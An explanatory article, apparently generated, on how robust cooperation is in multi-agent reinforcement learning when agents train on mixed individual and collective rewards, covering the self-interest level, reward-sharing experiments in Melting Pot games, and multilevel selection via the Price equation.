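# Robustness of cooperation in multi-agent systems trained on mixed individual and collective rewards

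## What does it mean to train agents on mixed individual and collective rewards?

In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several software agents learn by trial and error in a shared environment. Each agent acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over time. The designer can base that reward on the agent's own success, the whole group's, or a weighted mix of the two. Designers use mixes because agents that learn only from their own rewards can ruin a resource they all depend on, and a stake in the others' rewards gives each agent a reason to hold back. Agents that learn to cooperate this way may still stop cooperating when circumstances change.

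### The apple harvest

*Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022), a suite of multi-agent test environments, includes a game called Commons Harvest. Agents walk around a map and eat apples, each worth a reward of 1. An eaten apple may grow back, with a probability per time step that depends on how many apples remain within two cells: 0.025 if there are three or more, 0.005 if there are two, 0.001 if there is one, and zero if there are none, so a patch stripped bare never recovers. If its surroundings stay the same, an apple takes 40 steps on average to return with three or more apples nearby, 200 steps with two and 1,000 steps with one.

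An agent alone on the map has no reason to eat the last apple in a patch, except near the end of the game. When other agents are present, it does have a reason, because one of them may get there first. *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (Willis, Du and colleagues, 2025) uses a version with seven agents and six patches. It attributes the problem to an unequal split, in which the harvester keeps the entire benefit of an apple while all seven agents share the loss from slower regrowth.

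Each agent learns a policy, a rule that takes the agent's observation and returns a probability for every available action. In Commons Harvest, the observation is an image of the 11-by-11 block of cells around the agent, with nine rows ahead of it and one behind. The learning algorithm adjusts the policy to raise the agent's return, which is the sum of its rewards, each multiplied by a factor γ just below 1 for every step of delay.

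The usual formal model of such a situation is a Markov game. *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning* (Du, Leibo and colleagues, 2023) defines it by a set of agents, a set of states, a set of actions and a reward function for each agent, and a transition function, which gives the probability of each next state from the current state and all the agents' actions. "Markov" means that these probabilities don't depend on anything earlier. In the apple game, the state includes the position of every agent and every apple, but each agent sees only the part inside its own window. All the agents learn at the same time, so from each one's point of view the environment keeps changing as the others change their policies.

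The apple game is also a social dilemma: each agent can gain by defecting, but all do better if everyone cooperates than if everyone defects. The textbook example is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose once whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets, say, 2; if both defect, each gets 0; if only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the cooperator gets −2. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) argued in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* that in games like the apple game, cooperativeness is a property of whole policies, not single actions. Eating an apple is neither cooperative nor selfish by itself, but a policy of reliably leaving the last one is cooperative.

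Definitions of the dilemma differ in ways that matter for mixed rewards. Willis and colleagues require that the group's total reward rise whenever one agent switches from a defecting to a cooperating policy, whatever the others do. They also require that each agent do better by defecting against at least one combination of the others' policies, and that every agent do better under universal cooperation than under universal defection. Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *SocialJax*, a faster suite of similar games, do not require the total to rise with each switch. They require only that an agent do better under mutual cooperation than under mutual defection or when exploited, and that defecting earn more reward than cooperating either when few others cooperate ("fear") or when many do ("greed").

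In a stag hunt, two hunters get 4 each if they catch a stag together, while a hunter gets 3 for hunting hares whatever the other does and 0 for hunting the stag alone. This game passes Guo and colleagues' test. But if both are hunting hares and one switches to the stag, the total falls from 6 to 3, so even a reward based only on the total gives neither hunter a reason to switch first. The stricter definition excludes games in which switching to cooperation can lower the total, so under it a fully collective reward always favours cooperating.

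### The mixing formula and its units

Willis and colleagues let every agent keep a fraction s of its own reward, its self-interest share, and divide the rest equally among the other n − 1 agents. Agent i then learns from

$$r_i' = s\,r_i + \frac{1-s}{n-1}\sum_{j\neq i} r_j$$

where $r_j$ is the reward that agent j earned in the game itself. Take seven agents and s = 0.4. An apple now brings its eater 0.4 and each of the six others 0.1. These pieces add up to 1, so the exchange moves reward around without creating any.

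When s = 1, the second term vanishes and the agent is selfish. When s = 1/n, the coefficient on the others' rewards is (1 − 1/n)/(n − 1) = 1/n, so every reward counts equally and all agents receive the group's average. This is the collective reward, also called the team or common reward. The game's self-interest level is the largest s at which cooperating is still each agent's best choice, and it lies in the range from 1/n to 1.

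The share s is easy to misread, because its meaning depends on the size of the group. A steadier quantity is the other-regarding weight F, which is how much one unit of another agent's reward counts relative to one unit of one's own. It is the ratio of the two coefficients in the formula:

$$F = \frac{1-s}{(n-1)\,s} \qquad\text{and, turned round,}\qquad s = \frac{1}{1+(n-1)F}$$

For two agents, F is (1 − s)/s. Guo and colleagues use shares of 4/5, 2/3 and 4/7 in their two-player game, which correspond to weights of 1/4, 1/2 and 3/4. For seven agents, F is (1 − s)/(6s), and the same weights require shares of 2/5, 1/4 and 2/11. An agent that keeps half of its reward is therefore fully collective in a pair, but in a group of seven it gives another agent's reward only a sixth of the weight it gives its own.

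Other papers report the mix in other units. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) defines a "team spirit" τ for OpenAI Five, a system that played a five-against-five video game. Each hero is trained on (1 − τ) times its own reward plus τ times the team's mean reward. Since the mean includes the hero's own reward, the total weight on that reward is s = 1 − τ(n − 1)/n, where n is the team size. The table converts between the three units.

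| Other-regarding weight F | s, two agents | s, seven agents | Team spirit τ, seven agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (selfish) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1/4 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| 1/2 | 0.67 | 0.25 | 0.88 |
| 3/4 | 0.57 | 0.18 | 0.95 |
| 1 (collective) | 0.50 | 0.14 | 1 |

A team spirit of 0.7 sounds strongly communal, but among seven agents it makes a teammate's reward worth only a quarter of one's own.

*Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) combines an agent's own reward with the sum of the other agents' rewards. If that sum has weight a and the agent's own reward has weight 1 − a, then F = a/(1 − a) for any group size. The same fully collective reward for seven agents is therefore written as s = 1/7 in one paper, τ = 1 in another and a = 1/2 in a third.

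Some schemes cannot be described by a single number. Radke, Larson and Brecht (2022), in *The Importance of Credo in Multiagent Learning*, divide a population into teams and give each agent three weights that sum to 1: one on its own reward, one on its team's mean reward and one on the mean reward of the whole system. The scheme is equivalent to team spirit if the team weight is zero. Otherwise, a teammate's reward counts for more than that of an agent on another team, so each agent has two values of F, one for teammates and one for everyone else.

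Social Value Orientation, which *Social diversity and social preferences in mixed-motive reinforcement learning* (2020) adapts from social psychology, departs further from the formula. In Guo and colleagues' version, the agent has a target angle, and its actual angle is the arctangent of the ratio of the others' average reward to its own. The agent loses utility in proportion to the difference between the two angles. Once the others are doing better than the target implies, a further gain to them lowers the agent's utility, an effect that no positive F can reproduce. The 2020 paper also observes that experimenters had usually given all agents in a population the same mix, as the formula above does, although the mathematics doesn't require it.

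The same weight F appears in evolutionary theory. *Evolutionary Dynamics Within and Among Competing Groups* (Cooney, Levin and colleagues, 2022) weights an individual's own payoff by 1/(1 + F) and its partner's payoff by F/(1 + F) in a two-player encounter. This is the mixing formula with n = 2, even when the surrounding group is large. The replicator equation describes how a strategy spreads when it earns more than its rivals. *Coupled Replicator Equations for the Dynamics of Learning in Multiagent Systems* derives it as a special case of multi-agent reinforcement learning in continuous time, so evolutionary models of groups are also relevant to learning agents. Models of multilevel selection add competition between whole groups to the equation, which gives exact conditions under which a benefit to the group outweighs the individual's gain from defecting.

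### What may change

Cooperation is robust to a change if agents that cooperated before it go on cooperating after it. A difference between the conditions of training and the conditions of use is a distribution shift. *Diagnosis, Feedback, Adaptation* (2023), which deals with single agents, distinguishes shifts in the states an agent meets from shifts in the reward its user wants it to pursue. With several agents there is more that can move:

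- The reward mix may change, as when agents that learned from a collective reward pass to separate owners, each of whom counts only one agent's results.
- The payoffs may change. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number leaves the dilemma as it was, but making defection more lucrative relative to cooperation does not.
- The number of agents may change. This can alter the mix by stealth: at s = 0.4 the weight F is 1/4 among seven agents and 1/8 among thirteen. A test of group size has to state whether it holds s or F fixed.
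- The partners may change. Agapiou and colleagues place the agents under test among others that they never met in training, either as the majority ("resident" mode) or as the minority ("visitor" mode).
- The environment may change: the map, the look of the apples, the speed of regrowth.

A change to the environment can also change the incentives. If apples regrow more slowly, an agent still gets a reward of 1 for each apple, but the future reward it loses by stripping a patch is smaller or larger than before. An experimenter who varies the regrowth rate is therefore testing both kinds of change at once.

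### Frozen, still-learning and mix-conditioned policies

Whether an agent can respond to a new reward mix depends on where the reward enters its machinery. Q-learning, one of the standard algorithms that Du and colleagues review, shows this plainly. The agent keeps an estimate Q(o, a) of the return it can expect from taking action a on observing o, and after each step it updates

$$Q(o,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(o,a) + \alpha\left[\,r' + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(o',a')\,\right]$$

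Here α is a step size, r′ is the mixed reward and o′ is the next observation. The agent picks the action with the highest Q, so the reward affects its choice only through updates to Q.

When the updates stop, the policy is frozen, and its inputs usually don't include reward. The agents in Melting Pot, for example, receive only pixels. Suppose seven of them learn restraint at s = 1/7, and the experimenter then freezes them and sets s to 1. Their scores will change, but they will leave the last apple exactly as often as before, because the new incentive affects neither their policies nor their inputs. Their unchanged behaviour is therefore not evidence that cooperation withstands temptation.

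A frozen policy can still react to what it observes. Fewer apples, a crowded map or an aggressive neighbour all show up in the image, and a network with memory can treat a partner according to what that partner did earlier. A frozen agent can therefore respond to partners, group size and visible features of the environment, but not to the reward mix. It cannot observe a change in payoffs that alters only the reward for an apple, though it may detect one that alters how apples grow.

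Some policies are exceptions because they receive rewards as input. The policy in *Reward as Observation* (2026) takes only rewards and actions as its input. *Context Value Informed In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a related approach, in which the network's parameters stay fixed but its input includes a growing record of past observations, actions and rewards. Such an agent could in principle detect a new mix from the rewards it receives and adapt without parameter updates. It is therefore safe to call an agent's behaviour "frozen" only when no reward reaches its input, directly or through memory.

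If a policy keeps learning, by contrast, every update uses the new r′, and behaviour moves towards whatever the new mix favours. The pace depends on the learning algorithm and on how often the agent tries the alternatives. Agents that learned restraint under a collective reward may keep it for a while after s rises to 1 because unlearning takes time, and in a short test that delay could look like stability. The other agents are relearning too, so when one agent returns to stripping patches, it changes which actions bring the others the most reward.

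The remaining option is to make the reward mix an input to the agents. In *Emergent Reciprocity and Team Formation from Randomized Uncertain Social Preferences*, Baker (2020) draws new sharing weights for each pair of agents in every episode, and shows each agent a noisy copy of the weights along with a measure of how noisy it is. Earlier work had kept the mix fixed for a whole population. The training range includes the purely selfish game, with no sharing and no noise, so Baker can switch the agents to that game afterwards without giving them an unfamiliar input.

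Self-driving research uses the same technique for a different purpose. *TerraTransfer* (2026) samples new reward weights for each simulated driver every episode and includes them in the driver's observations, and *CounterPlay* (2026) changes a frozen policy's driving style by changing only that input. These weights apply to aspects of an agent's own driving, such as comfort and speed, rather than to other drivers' rewards, but the technique can be applied to either.

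A mix-conditioned policy can change its behaviour at the next step, without relearning, when the mix in its input changes. How well it adapts depends on its training, and a mix outside the range it trained on is a distribution shift. If an operator changes the real rewards but not the input, the policy keeps acting on the old mix, as an ordinary frozen policy would.

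## How much collective reward does cooperation need?

A designer who mixes individual and collective rewards has to choose the proportions. In simple games a short calculation settles the choice, and the usual place to start is the linear public goods game. Each of n agents begins with one unit and puts any part of it into a common fund. The fund grows by a factor k, and every agent then receives an equal share of it, including those that put nothing in. An agent that contributes $x_i$ earns

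$$r_i = 1 - x_i + \frac{k}{n}\sum_{j} x_j$$

The game is a social dilemma when k is between 1 and n. Each contributed unit becomes k units for the group but returns only k/n of a unit to the contributor, so a selfish agent keeps everything.

### Where contributing starts to pay

Suppose the agents learn from the mixed reward with a self-interest share of s. Contributing one more unit changes the agent's own reward by k/n − 1 and every other agent's reward by k/n. Its mixed reward therefore changes by

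$$s\left(\frac{k}{n}-1\right) + (n-1)\cdot\frac{1-s}{n-1}\cdot\frac{k}{n} \;=\; \frac{k}{n} - s$$

Contributing increases an agent's mixed reward exactly when s is below k/n. The contributor gives up one unit of its own reward, which lowers its mixed reward by s. Its contribution also raises everyone's reward by k/n, including its own, and because the weights in the mix add up to 1, this raises the mixed reward by k/n. Neither change depends on the other agents' contributions, so below the threshold an agent does best by contributing, regardless of what the others do.

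In the two-player version, if helping costs the helper c and gives its partner b, it changes the helper's mixed reward by (1 − s)b − sc. This is positive when s is below b/(b + c), or equivalently when the other-regarding weight F is above c/b. In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 2, 0, 4 and −2, cooperating costs 2 and gives the partner 4, so each player must weight the other's reward more than half as much as its own.

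The same rule covers both games: cooperating pays when F exceeds the cooperator's own loss divided by the total gain to everyone else. In the public goods game the loss is 1 − k/n and the others gain (n − 1)k/n between them, which gives

$$F > \frac{n-k}{k\,(n-1)}$$

Apt and Schäfer (2011) had already derived an equivalent threshold in *Selfishness Level of Strategic Games*. They add a fraction β of the group's total payoff to each player's full payoff, then find the smallest β at which some outcome that is best for the group is also a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no player gains by changing its own choice alone. For the public goods game, this β is (1 − k/n)/(k − 1). Each player gives its own payoff a weight of 1 + β and everyone else's a weight of β, so F is β/(1 + β), and substituting their result gives the threshold above. Apt and Schäfer note that the temptation to free-ride grows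 with the number of players and shrinks as the multiplier rises, and that experimental economists have observed both effects in people.

### Margin

In a game with five agents and a multiplier of 3, the self-interest level s* is 3/5. Agents that keep half of their own reward should therefore contribute, with a margin of 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1. The margin is s* minus the share of their own reward that agents keep, so it is negative when that share is too high for cooperation to be worthwhile.

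If the multiplier falls to 2, s* falls to 0.4. Agents at s = 0.5 then have a margin of −0.1 and should defect, even though their reward mix is unchanged. The switch comes at k = 2.5, after the multiplier has dropped by a sixth.

If the group instead grows to ten while k stays at 3, s* falls to 0.3. If the designer keeps s at 0.5, the weight F falls from 0.25 to 0.11. To keep F at 0.25, the designer has to lower s to about 0.308.

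| Situation | s | s* | Margin | F | F needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 agents, k = 3 | 0.50 | 0.60 | +0.10 | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| 5 agents, k = 2 | 0.50 | 0.40 | −0.10 | 0.25 | 0.38 |
| 10 agents, k = 3, s held fixed | 0.50 | 0.30 | −0.20 | 0.11 | 0.26 |
| 10 agents, k = 3, F held fixed | 0.308 | 0.30 | −0.008 | 0.25 | 0.26 |

Cooperation fails in both ten-agent cases, but by a much smaller margin when F is fixed. An agent gains 0.2 in mixed reward for each unit it withholds with s fixed, but less than 0.01 with F fixed. Noisy learners might take a long time to detect the smaller gain, and a slight rise in the multiplier would restore the incentive to contribute in that case. The incentive to contribute disappears once the group reaches six agents at s = 0.5, and nine at F = 0.25.

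Whether holding F fixed is the safer policy depends on how a larger group changes the benefits of cooperating. *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* (Willis, Du and colleagues, 2023) analyses a many-player prisoner's dilemma in which a cooperator gives up c and provides a total benefit of b, split among the others. In Apt and Schäfer's version, each of the others receives the full b. The table gives the results for both versions, and for the public goods game, in the two units.

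| What a cooperator provides | F needed as n grows | s* as n grows |
|---|---|---|
| b to each of the others | c/(b(n − 1)), falling | b/(b + c), constant |
| b in total, split among the others | c/b, constant | b/(b + c(n − 1)), falling |
| k for each unit, split among all n | (n − k)/(k(n − 1)), rising towards 1/k | k/n, falling |

A clean river that serves every newcomer equally well resembles the top row, where a fixed s is enough. A fixed harvest divided among more and more agents is closer to the other two rows. In the public goods game, the required F never exceeds 1/k, so with a multiplier of k = 3, agents that weight each other's rewards at a third of their own should contribute in a group of any size.

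Margins in s are also hard to compare across group sizes. With a hundred agents and k = 3, s* is 0.03 and the fully collective reward corresponds to s = 0.01, so the margin can be at most 0.02.

### The self-interest level

Willis and colleagues define the self-interest level for any game in which agents choose between cooperating (C) and defecting (D). Write $a_{-i}$ for the choices of everyone except agent i, and $R_i'$ for agent i's reward after sharing. Then

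$$s^* = \max\{\, s : R_i'(C, a_{-i}; s) > R_i'(D, a_{-i}; s)\ \text{ for every } i \text{ and every } a_{-i} \,\}$$

s* is a boundary rather than a maximum, since cooperating and defecting can give a player equal rewards at s* itself. Their example is a prisoner's dilemma in which mutual cooperation gives each player 3, mutual defection gives each player 1, and a lone defector receives 4 while its partner receives 0. At s = 3/4, a player ends up with 3 if its partner cooperates and 1 if its partner defects, regardless of its own choice. Any smaller s makes cooperation strictly better.

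The condition has to hold for every combination of the others' choices, so it is stricter than Apt and Schäfer's. The difference shows up in a stag hunt where two stag hunters get 4 each, two hare hunters get 1 each, and if they choose differently, the hare hunter gets 3 and the stag hunter gets 0. Hunting the stag together is already an equilibrium, so Apt and Schäfer's measure is zero and the game needs no sharing. But a hunter who expects the other to hunt hares still prefers hares, and Willis and colleagues find that removing this preference requires each hunter to keep less than 2/3 of their own reward. Roesch, Leonardos and Du (2024) prove in *The Selfishness Level of Social Dilemmas* that adding just enough of the group's payoff to meet Apt and Schäfer's condition can turn a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, in which mutual defection is still an equilibrium. The stricter condition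 is more useful for agents that learn by trial and error, because they may well start out defecting.

Rescaling all the payoffs or adding a constant to them doesn't change s*. By contrast, *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (2026) proves that a fixed bonus large enough to secure cooperation can become too small once the payoffs grow. Repeating a game a known number of times doesn't change s* either. Players play the last round as a one-shot game, and the same reasoning then applies to each earlier round in turn.

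A single threshold may not be enough for the many games that offer degrees of cooperation. In *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, Willis and colleagues describe a public goods game in which the fund multiplies contributions by $k_1$ up to some amount and by a smaller $k_2$ beyond it. With five agents, $k_1 = 3$ and $k_2 = 2$, agents at s = 0.5 contribute only up to that amount. They contribute everything only when s is below 0.4.

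Cooperation needs even more collective reward when agents choose from a continuous range of actions. Apt and Schäfer show that in a standard continuous model of the tragedy of the commons, no finite β makes the best outcome for the group an equilibrium. Near that outcome, taking slightly more barely reduces the group's reward, but the taker's own gain is not negligible, so an agent with any preference for its own reward takes slightly too much. Only a fully collective reward eliminates overuse, although a high F may leave very little of it. Experimenters who use such a game therefore have to decide how small a shortfall from the group's optimum to ignore.

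### Unequal agents and unequal transfers

So far, every agent has kept the same share and had the same effect on the others. *Introspection Dynamics with Mutation in Additive Games* (2026) considers a public goods game in which each player has its own multiplier, and finds that a selfish player's incentive to contribute depends on how that multiplier compares with the size of the group. If each multiplier applies to the player's own contributions and the players share rewards, the earlier calculation gives each player a threshold equal to its multiplier divided by n. With four agents at a multiplier of 3 and a fifth at 2, the thresholds are 0.6 for the four and 0.4 for the fifth, so at s = 0.5 only the fifth agent holds back. A common share must be below 0.4 for everyone to contribute, so the least productive contributor determines s* for the whole group.

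Agents can also share unequally. Willis and colleagues describe the sharing with a matrix whose entry $t_{ij}$ is the fraction of agent i's reward that goes to agent j. Each row adds up to 1, and the diagonal entries are the fractions the agents keep. Among the matrices that make cooperation every agent's best choice, they look for the one whose smallest diagonal entry is as large as possible. That entry is the general self-interest level, g*. The value of g* can't be lower than s*, since equal sharing is one of the permitted arrangements.

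Unequal sharing can let players keep more of their own rewards and still cooperate. Suppose three players are in a circle, where defecting earns a player 1 and cooperating gives 3 to only the next player. Under equal sharing, s* is 3/5, because a cooperator gives up 3/5 of a unit and gets back a fifth of the 3 it provided. But half of what each player gives away goes to someone whose choice doesn't affect the giver's own reward. If each player instead gives a quarter of its reward to the player whose help it depends on, and nothing to the other, everyone can keep 3/4, so g* is 3/4. With ten players in the circle, s* falls to 1/4 while g* stays at 3/4.

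Targeted sharing doesn't always reduce how much reward agents must share. In a game that Willis and colleagues call Tycoon, one player deals with all the others, who don't deal with each other. The tycoon has to give every one of them a reason to cooperate, so g* is no higher than s* and falls as the group grows. *Resolving Social Dilemmas with Minimal Reward Transfer* (Willis, Du and colleagues, 2025), a short summary of this work, describes the general pattern. As the population grows, g* holds steady if agents mainly affect a few neighbours, but tends to zero if every agent affects every other.

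Unequal stakes call for unequal transfers even between two players. Willis and colleagues take the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3, 0, 4 and 1 and triple one player's rewards, with a tiny adjustment so that its cooperation still benefits the group. Each player can then keep half of its own reward. The player with the smaller rewards must give its partner the entire other half to secure cooperation, while the player with the larger rewards needs to give only 1/18 in return. But keeping more than half would tempt the player with the larger rewards to defect, so it must also give up the remaining 8/18, which can only go to the other player. The rule guarantees cooperation regardless of whether the resulting split is fair.

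Willis and colleagues present these transfers as a contract that self-interested players could sign before the game starts. The contract requires a reward that all players value equally and some way to enforce the agreement, and a player who expects the others to cooperate anyway may refuse to sign. A designer who sets the training reward for every agent doesn't need their consent, but if the agents have different owners, the owners would have to negotiate.

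### Estimating the level by experiment

In a game like the apple harvest, nobody can list every policy to check the definition directly. Roesch and colleagues took a first step for two-player games that unfold over time. They treat each critical moment as a small matrix game, compute how much of the group's payoff each would need, and take the largest value. This was too complex to compute for their many-agent experiments on versions of Harvest and Clean Up, so they set β by hand. A β of 100 clearly improved the group's results in both games, but it corresponds to F = 0.99, an almost fully collective reward. The result therefore doesn't show how much less would have been enough.

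Willis and colleagues estimated the level by training agents in three games from the Melting Pot suite. In place of the definition, they used a measurable quantity, the largest s at which agents collect as much in total as they do under the best-performing mix tried. The first game was Commons Harvest, the seven-agent apple game. In Clean Up, seven agents also eat apples, but they must keep a nearby river clean for the apples to grow, and growth stops altogether once pollution reaches 40 per cent. In Externality Mushrooms, five agents choose among four kinds of mushroom: one rewards only the eater, one rewards everyone, one rewards everyone except the eater, and one destroys mushrooms of the first kind.

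Each agent had its own neural network and learned with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used algorithm that limits how far a single update can move a policy. Training had two phases, which Willis and colleagues ran with five random seeds:

- In pretraining, every agent kept its whole reward. A single agent learned the game alone, and further agents joined one at a time until the group was full.
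- In the main phase, the now selfish policies went on learning while the amount of sharing rose in steps. The other-regarding weight F went through 1/20, 1/10, 1/5, 1/3, 2/5, 1/2, 3/5 and 3/4 to 1.

Each stage lasted 9,000 episodes of 2,000 time steps. The agents started from selfish policies to make the test hard. If agents leave a selfish equilibrium once they share enough of their rewards, they would probably learn to cooperate from any starting point. Raising the sharing gradually reduced the risk that a sudden change of reward would make the agents forget what they had learned.

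To estimate s*, Willis and colleagues took the share with the highest average total reward and compared the other shares with it using Dunnett's test, which compares several groups with a single reference group. Their estimate is the largest share that was not significantly worse, at a threshold of p = 0.1.

### Commons Harvest and Clean Up

In the apple game without reward sharing, groups of two to four selfish agents kept their patches alive in all five seeds. Groups of five to seven ate every apple early in the episode, so nothing grew back and each agent ended up with less than if they had all held back. Willis and colleagues explain that in groups this large, each agent bore too little of the shared loss to restrain itself.

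The apples recovered only when agents shared a good deal of their reward. The table gives the average total reward around the threshold, with the standard deviation across seeds in brackets.

| s | F | Commons Harvest | Clean Up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.33 | 0.33 | 295 (171) | 3,646 (416) |
| 0.29 | 0.40 | 540 (45) | 4,173 (374) |
| 0.25 | 0.50 | 510 (48) | 4,613 (439) |
| 0.22 | 0.60 | 524 (30) | 4,289 (674) |

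For Commons Harvest, Willis and colleagues put s* between 0.29 and 0.33, which means that each agent has to value another agent's apple between a third and two fifths as much as its own. Recovery is abrupt. At F = 0.2, the standard deviation (231) was larger than the mean (208), which suggests that only some of the five seeds had recovered, but by F = 0.4 all of them had.

The collapse at five agents suggests a milder dilemma than the measured s* for seven agents does. In a linear public goods game, selfish agents contribute as long as k is larger than n, so a breakdown between four and five agents would imply a k between 4 and 5 and, for seven agents, an s* of 0.57 to 0.71. The measured s* is about half that. Either the damage from overharvesting isn't linear, or agents that have learned to strip patches need a stronger incentive to stop than they would have needed to avoid starting. In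 either case, the size at which a selfish group collapses is a poor guide to how much sharing a larger group will need.

For Clean Up, the estimate is 0.25 to 0.29, or a weight between two fifths and a half. Recordings of one run show that, before sharing, three agents cleaned the river at the start of an episode, left to pick apples as soon as some appeared, and went back only when the apples ran out. After training with sharing, one of the three had become a full-time cleaner that picked no apples and received its reward from the other agents' rewards.

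This estimate depends on the significance threshold. At s = 0.29 the test gave p = 0.06, which counts as significantly worse at 0.1 but not at the more common 0.05. At 0.05 the range for Clean Up would be 0.29 to 0.33, the same as for Commons Harvest, so the data don't firmly establish that Clean Up is the harder of the two. With only five seeds, the test can also easily miss a real shortfall. Because the method accepts any share that isn't demonstrably worse, a missed shortfall makes s* look higher than it is.

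A group can also pass this comparison while performing far below its best. The seven apple-pickers together never collected as much as a single trained agent did alone. Even on the fully collective reward, all seven would have done better if one had followed the solitary agent's policy while the other six stood in an empty corner. Willis and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of coordinating agents that learn independently. Here, s* marks the point beyond which more sharing brings no detectable improvement for these particular learners.

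### A game that only looked like a dilemma

In Externality Mushrooms, total reward fell slightly as sharing increased. Willis and colleagues conclude that eating green mushrooms rather than red ones is the better choice even for a selfish agent. A red mushroom gives 1 to the agent that eats it, and a green one gives 2, split among all five agents. The immediate rewards look like a social dilemma, since the agent gets 1 from eating red and only 0.4 from eating green. But eating a mushroom makes more of the same colour grow, so an agent that eats green ones also gains later when others eat the new ones.

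Agents that began with all five players present didn't learn to eat green mushrooms, because the reward arrives many steps later and through other agents' actions. They ate red ones almost exclusively and earned little. Agents that started alone and gained companions one by one did learn to eat green mushrooms, partly because each one gives every agent more reward in a smaller group. When Willis and colleagues mixed the two kinds of policy in different proportions, total reward was highest with one "defector" in the group, which their definition of a social dilemma rules out. A poor result from selfish training is therefore weak evidence of a conflict of interest, since the agents may have failed to learn what was good for them.

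### Where the agents start

Willis and colleagues checked the two estimates by training new groups without the gradual build-up. Every agent started with a policy trained alone, so it had learned how the game worked but had never encountered another agent. These groups didn't learn to cooperate without reward sharing, but they did at s* and with the fully collective reward. Total reward was highest at s* in both games.

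Groups whose self-interest was slightly above the estimated range for s* also learned to cooperate, but more slowly, so agents can cooperate with more self-interest than the estimate. Just above it, cooperation and mutual defection may both be stable, in which case the outcome depends on how the agents behave at the start. Agents with no selfish habits can learn to cooperate at that level, but agents that have already learned to strip the patches may keep doing so. Willis and colleagues recommend s* because it is low enough to get a group out of a selfish equilibrium.

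If both outcomes are stable just above s*, a group that already cooperates might keep cooperating when sharing falls slightly. These experiments can't confirm this, because they only increased sharing and never reduced it after agents had learned to cooperate. The evidence also comes from just two games, each with seven agents. Guo and colleagues have since tried several reward mixes in nine games, but left formally estimating self-interest levels to future work.

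## When can selection between groups sustain cooperation?

Reward sharing secures cooperation by changing what each individual gains. In evolution, cooperation can also last without such a change. Defectors out-reproduce cooperators within every group, but groups with many cooperators outgrow groups with few, and cooperation survives if the second effect is stronger. In models of multilevel selection, which effect is stronger depends on the payoffs, the number and size of the groups, and how much the groups differ.

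### Losing in every group, gaining overall

Suppose two groups have 100 members each, with 80 cooperators in group A and 20 in group B. If nobody cooperated, everyone would have one offspring. A cooperator gives up its one offspring, and its help adds three offspring in total, spread evenly over all members of its group. The help adds 2.4 offspring per member in group A and 0.6 in group B.

| | Cooperators before | Offspring per cooperator | Offspring per defector | Cooperators after |
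|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 80 of 100 (80%) | 2.4 | 3.4 | 192 of 260 (74%) |
| Group B | 20 of 100 (20%) | 0.6 | 1.6 | 12 of 140 (9%) |
| Both | 100 of 200 (50%) | 2.04 | 1.96 | 204 of 400 (51%) |

The share of cooperators falls within each group but rises in the whole population, because group A produces almost twice as many offspring as group B.

Some biologists have compared this reversal to Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern in pooled data disappears or reverses within each subgroup. For example, the University of California at Berkeley admitted a smaller proportion of women than of men overall, but not department by department, because women tended to apply to departments that rejected most applicants. Gardner (2015), in *The genetical theory of multilevel selection*, considers the comparison poor. At Berkeley, a separate factor explained the overall pattern, whereas group A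 grows faster because it contains more cooperators.

The Price equation, which George Price published in the early 1970s, separates the two effects. Let $z_i$ be 1 if individual i cooperates and 0 if it defects, and let $w_i$ be its relative fitness, meaning its number of offspring divided by the population average. The change in the average of z over one generation is

$$\Delta \bar z = \mathrm{Cov}(w_i, z_i) + \mathrm{E}(w_i\,\Delta z_i)$$

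where $\Delta z_i$ is the difference between an individual's offspring and the individual itself. If offspring always behave like their parents, the second term is zero. The covariance then accounts for the whole change, and it splits into two parts:

$$\mathrm{Cov}(w_i, z_i) = \mathrm{Cov}_j(W_j, Z_j) + \mathrm{E}_j\big[\mathrm{Cov}_k(w_{jk}, z_{jk})\big]$$

$W_j$ and $Z_j$ are the average fitness and cooperation in group j, and k runs over the members of that group. The first part measures selection between groups, and the second measures the average selection within them. In the example, the groups' relative fitnesses are 1.3 and 0.7, so the between-group part is +0.09. The within-group part is −0.08, and the two add up to 0.01, the rise from 50 to 51 per cent.

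The Price equation is true by definition, so it can't predict whether cooperation will last. Critics have likened it to a footballer's explanation that a team wins by scoring more goals than its opponents. Gardner (2020) replies in *Price's equation made clear* that the equation is useful because it defines selection in full generality, and that predictions come from models with more specific assumptions.

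Running the example for more generations shows why prediction needs those assumptions. If the two groups keep growing by the same rules, cooperators make up 53 per cent of the population in the second generation, 51 per cent in the third and 43 per cent in the fourth. By then group A makes up 95 per cent of the population, so selection between groups can have very little further effect. Defectors are still spreading inside group A, and nothing in the example produces new groups made up mostly of cooperators.

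### Groups that split

In 2006 Traulsen and Nowak published a model in which new groups form when old ones split. Lehmann, Keller and colleagues (2007), in *Group selection and kin selection*, set it out as follows. A population consists of m groups, each with at most n members. A cooperator pays a cost c and provides a benefit b, which the other members of its group share. Time then proceeds in steps:

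1. One individual in the whole population reproduces. Its chance of doing so is proportional to its payoff, and the offspring joins its parent's group.
2. If the group has reached its maximum size, a random member usually dies.
3. Occasionally, with a small probability q, the full group splits in two instead. A random group then disappears, which keeps the number of groups at m.

Defectors reproduce faster than the cooperators around them. But groups with more cooperators fill up faster, so they split more often.

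Traulsen and Nowak asked how likely the descendants of a single cooperator are to take over a population of defectors. If behaviour did not affect reproduction, the chance would be 1/(nm), the same as for any other individual. Selection favours cooperation if the actual chance is higher.

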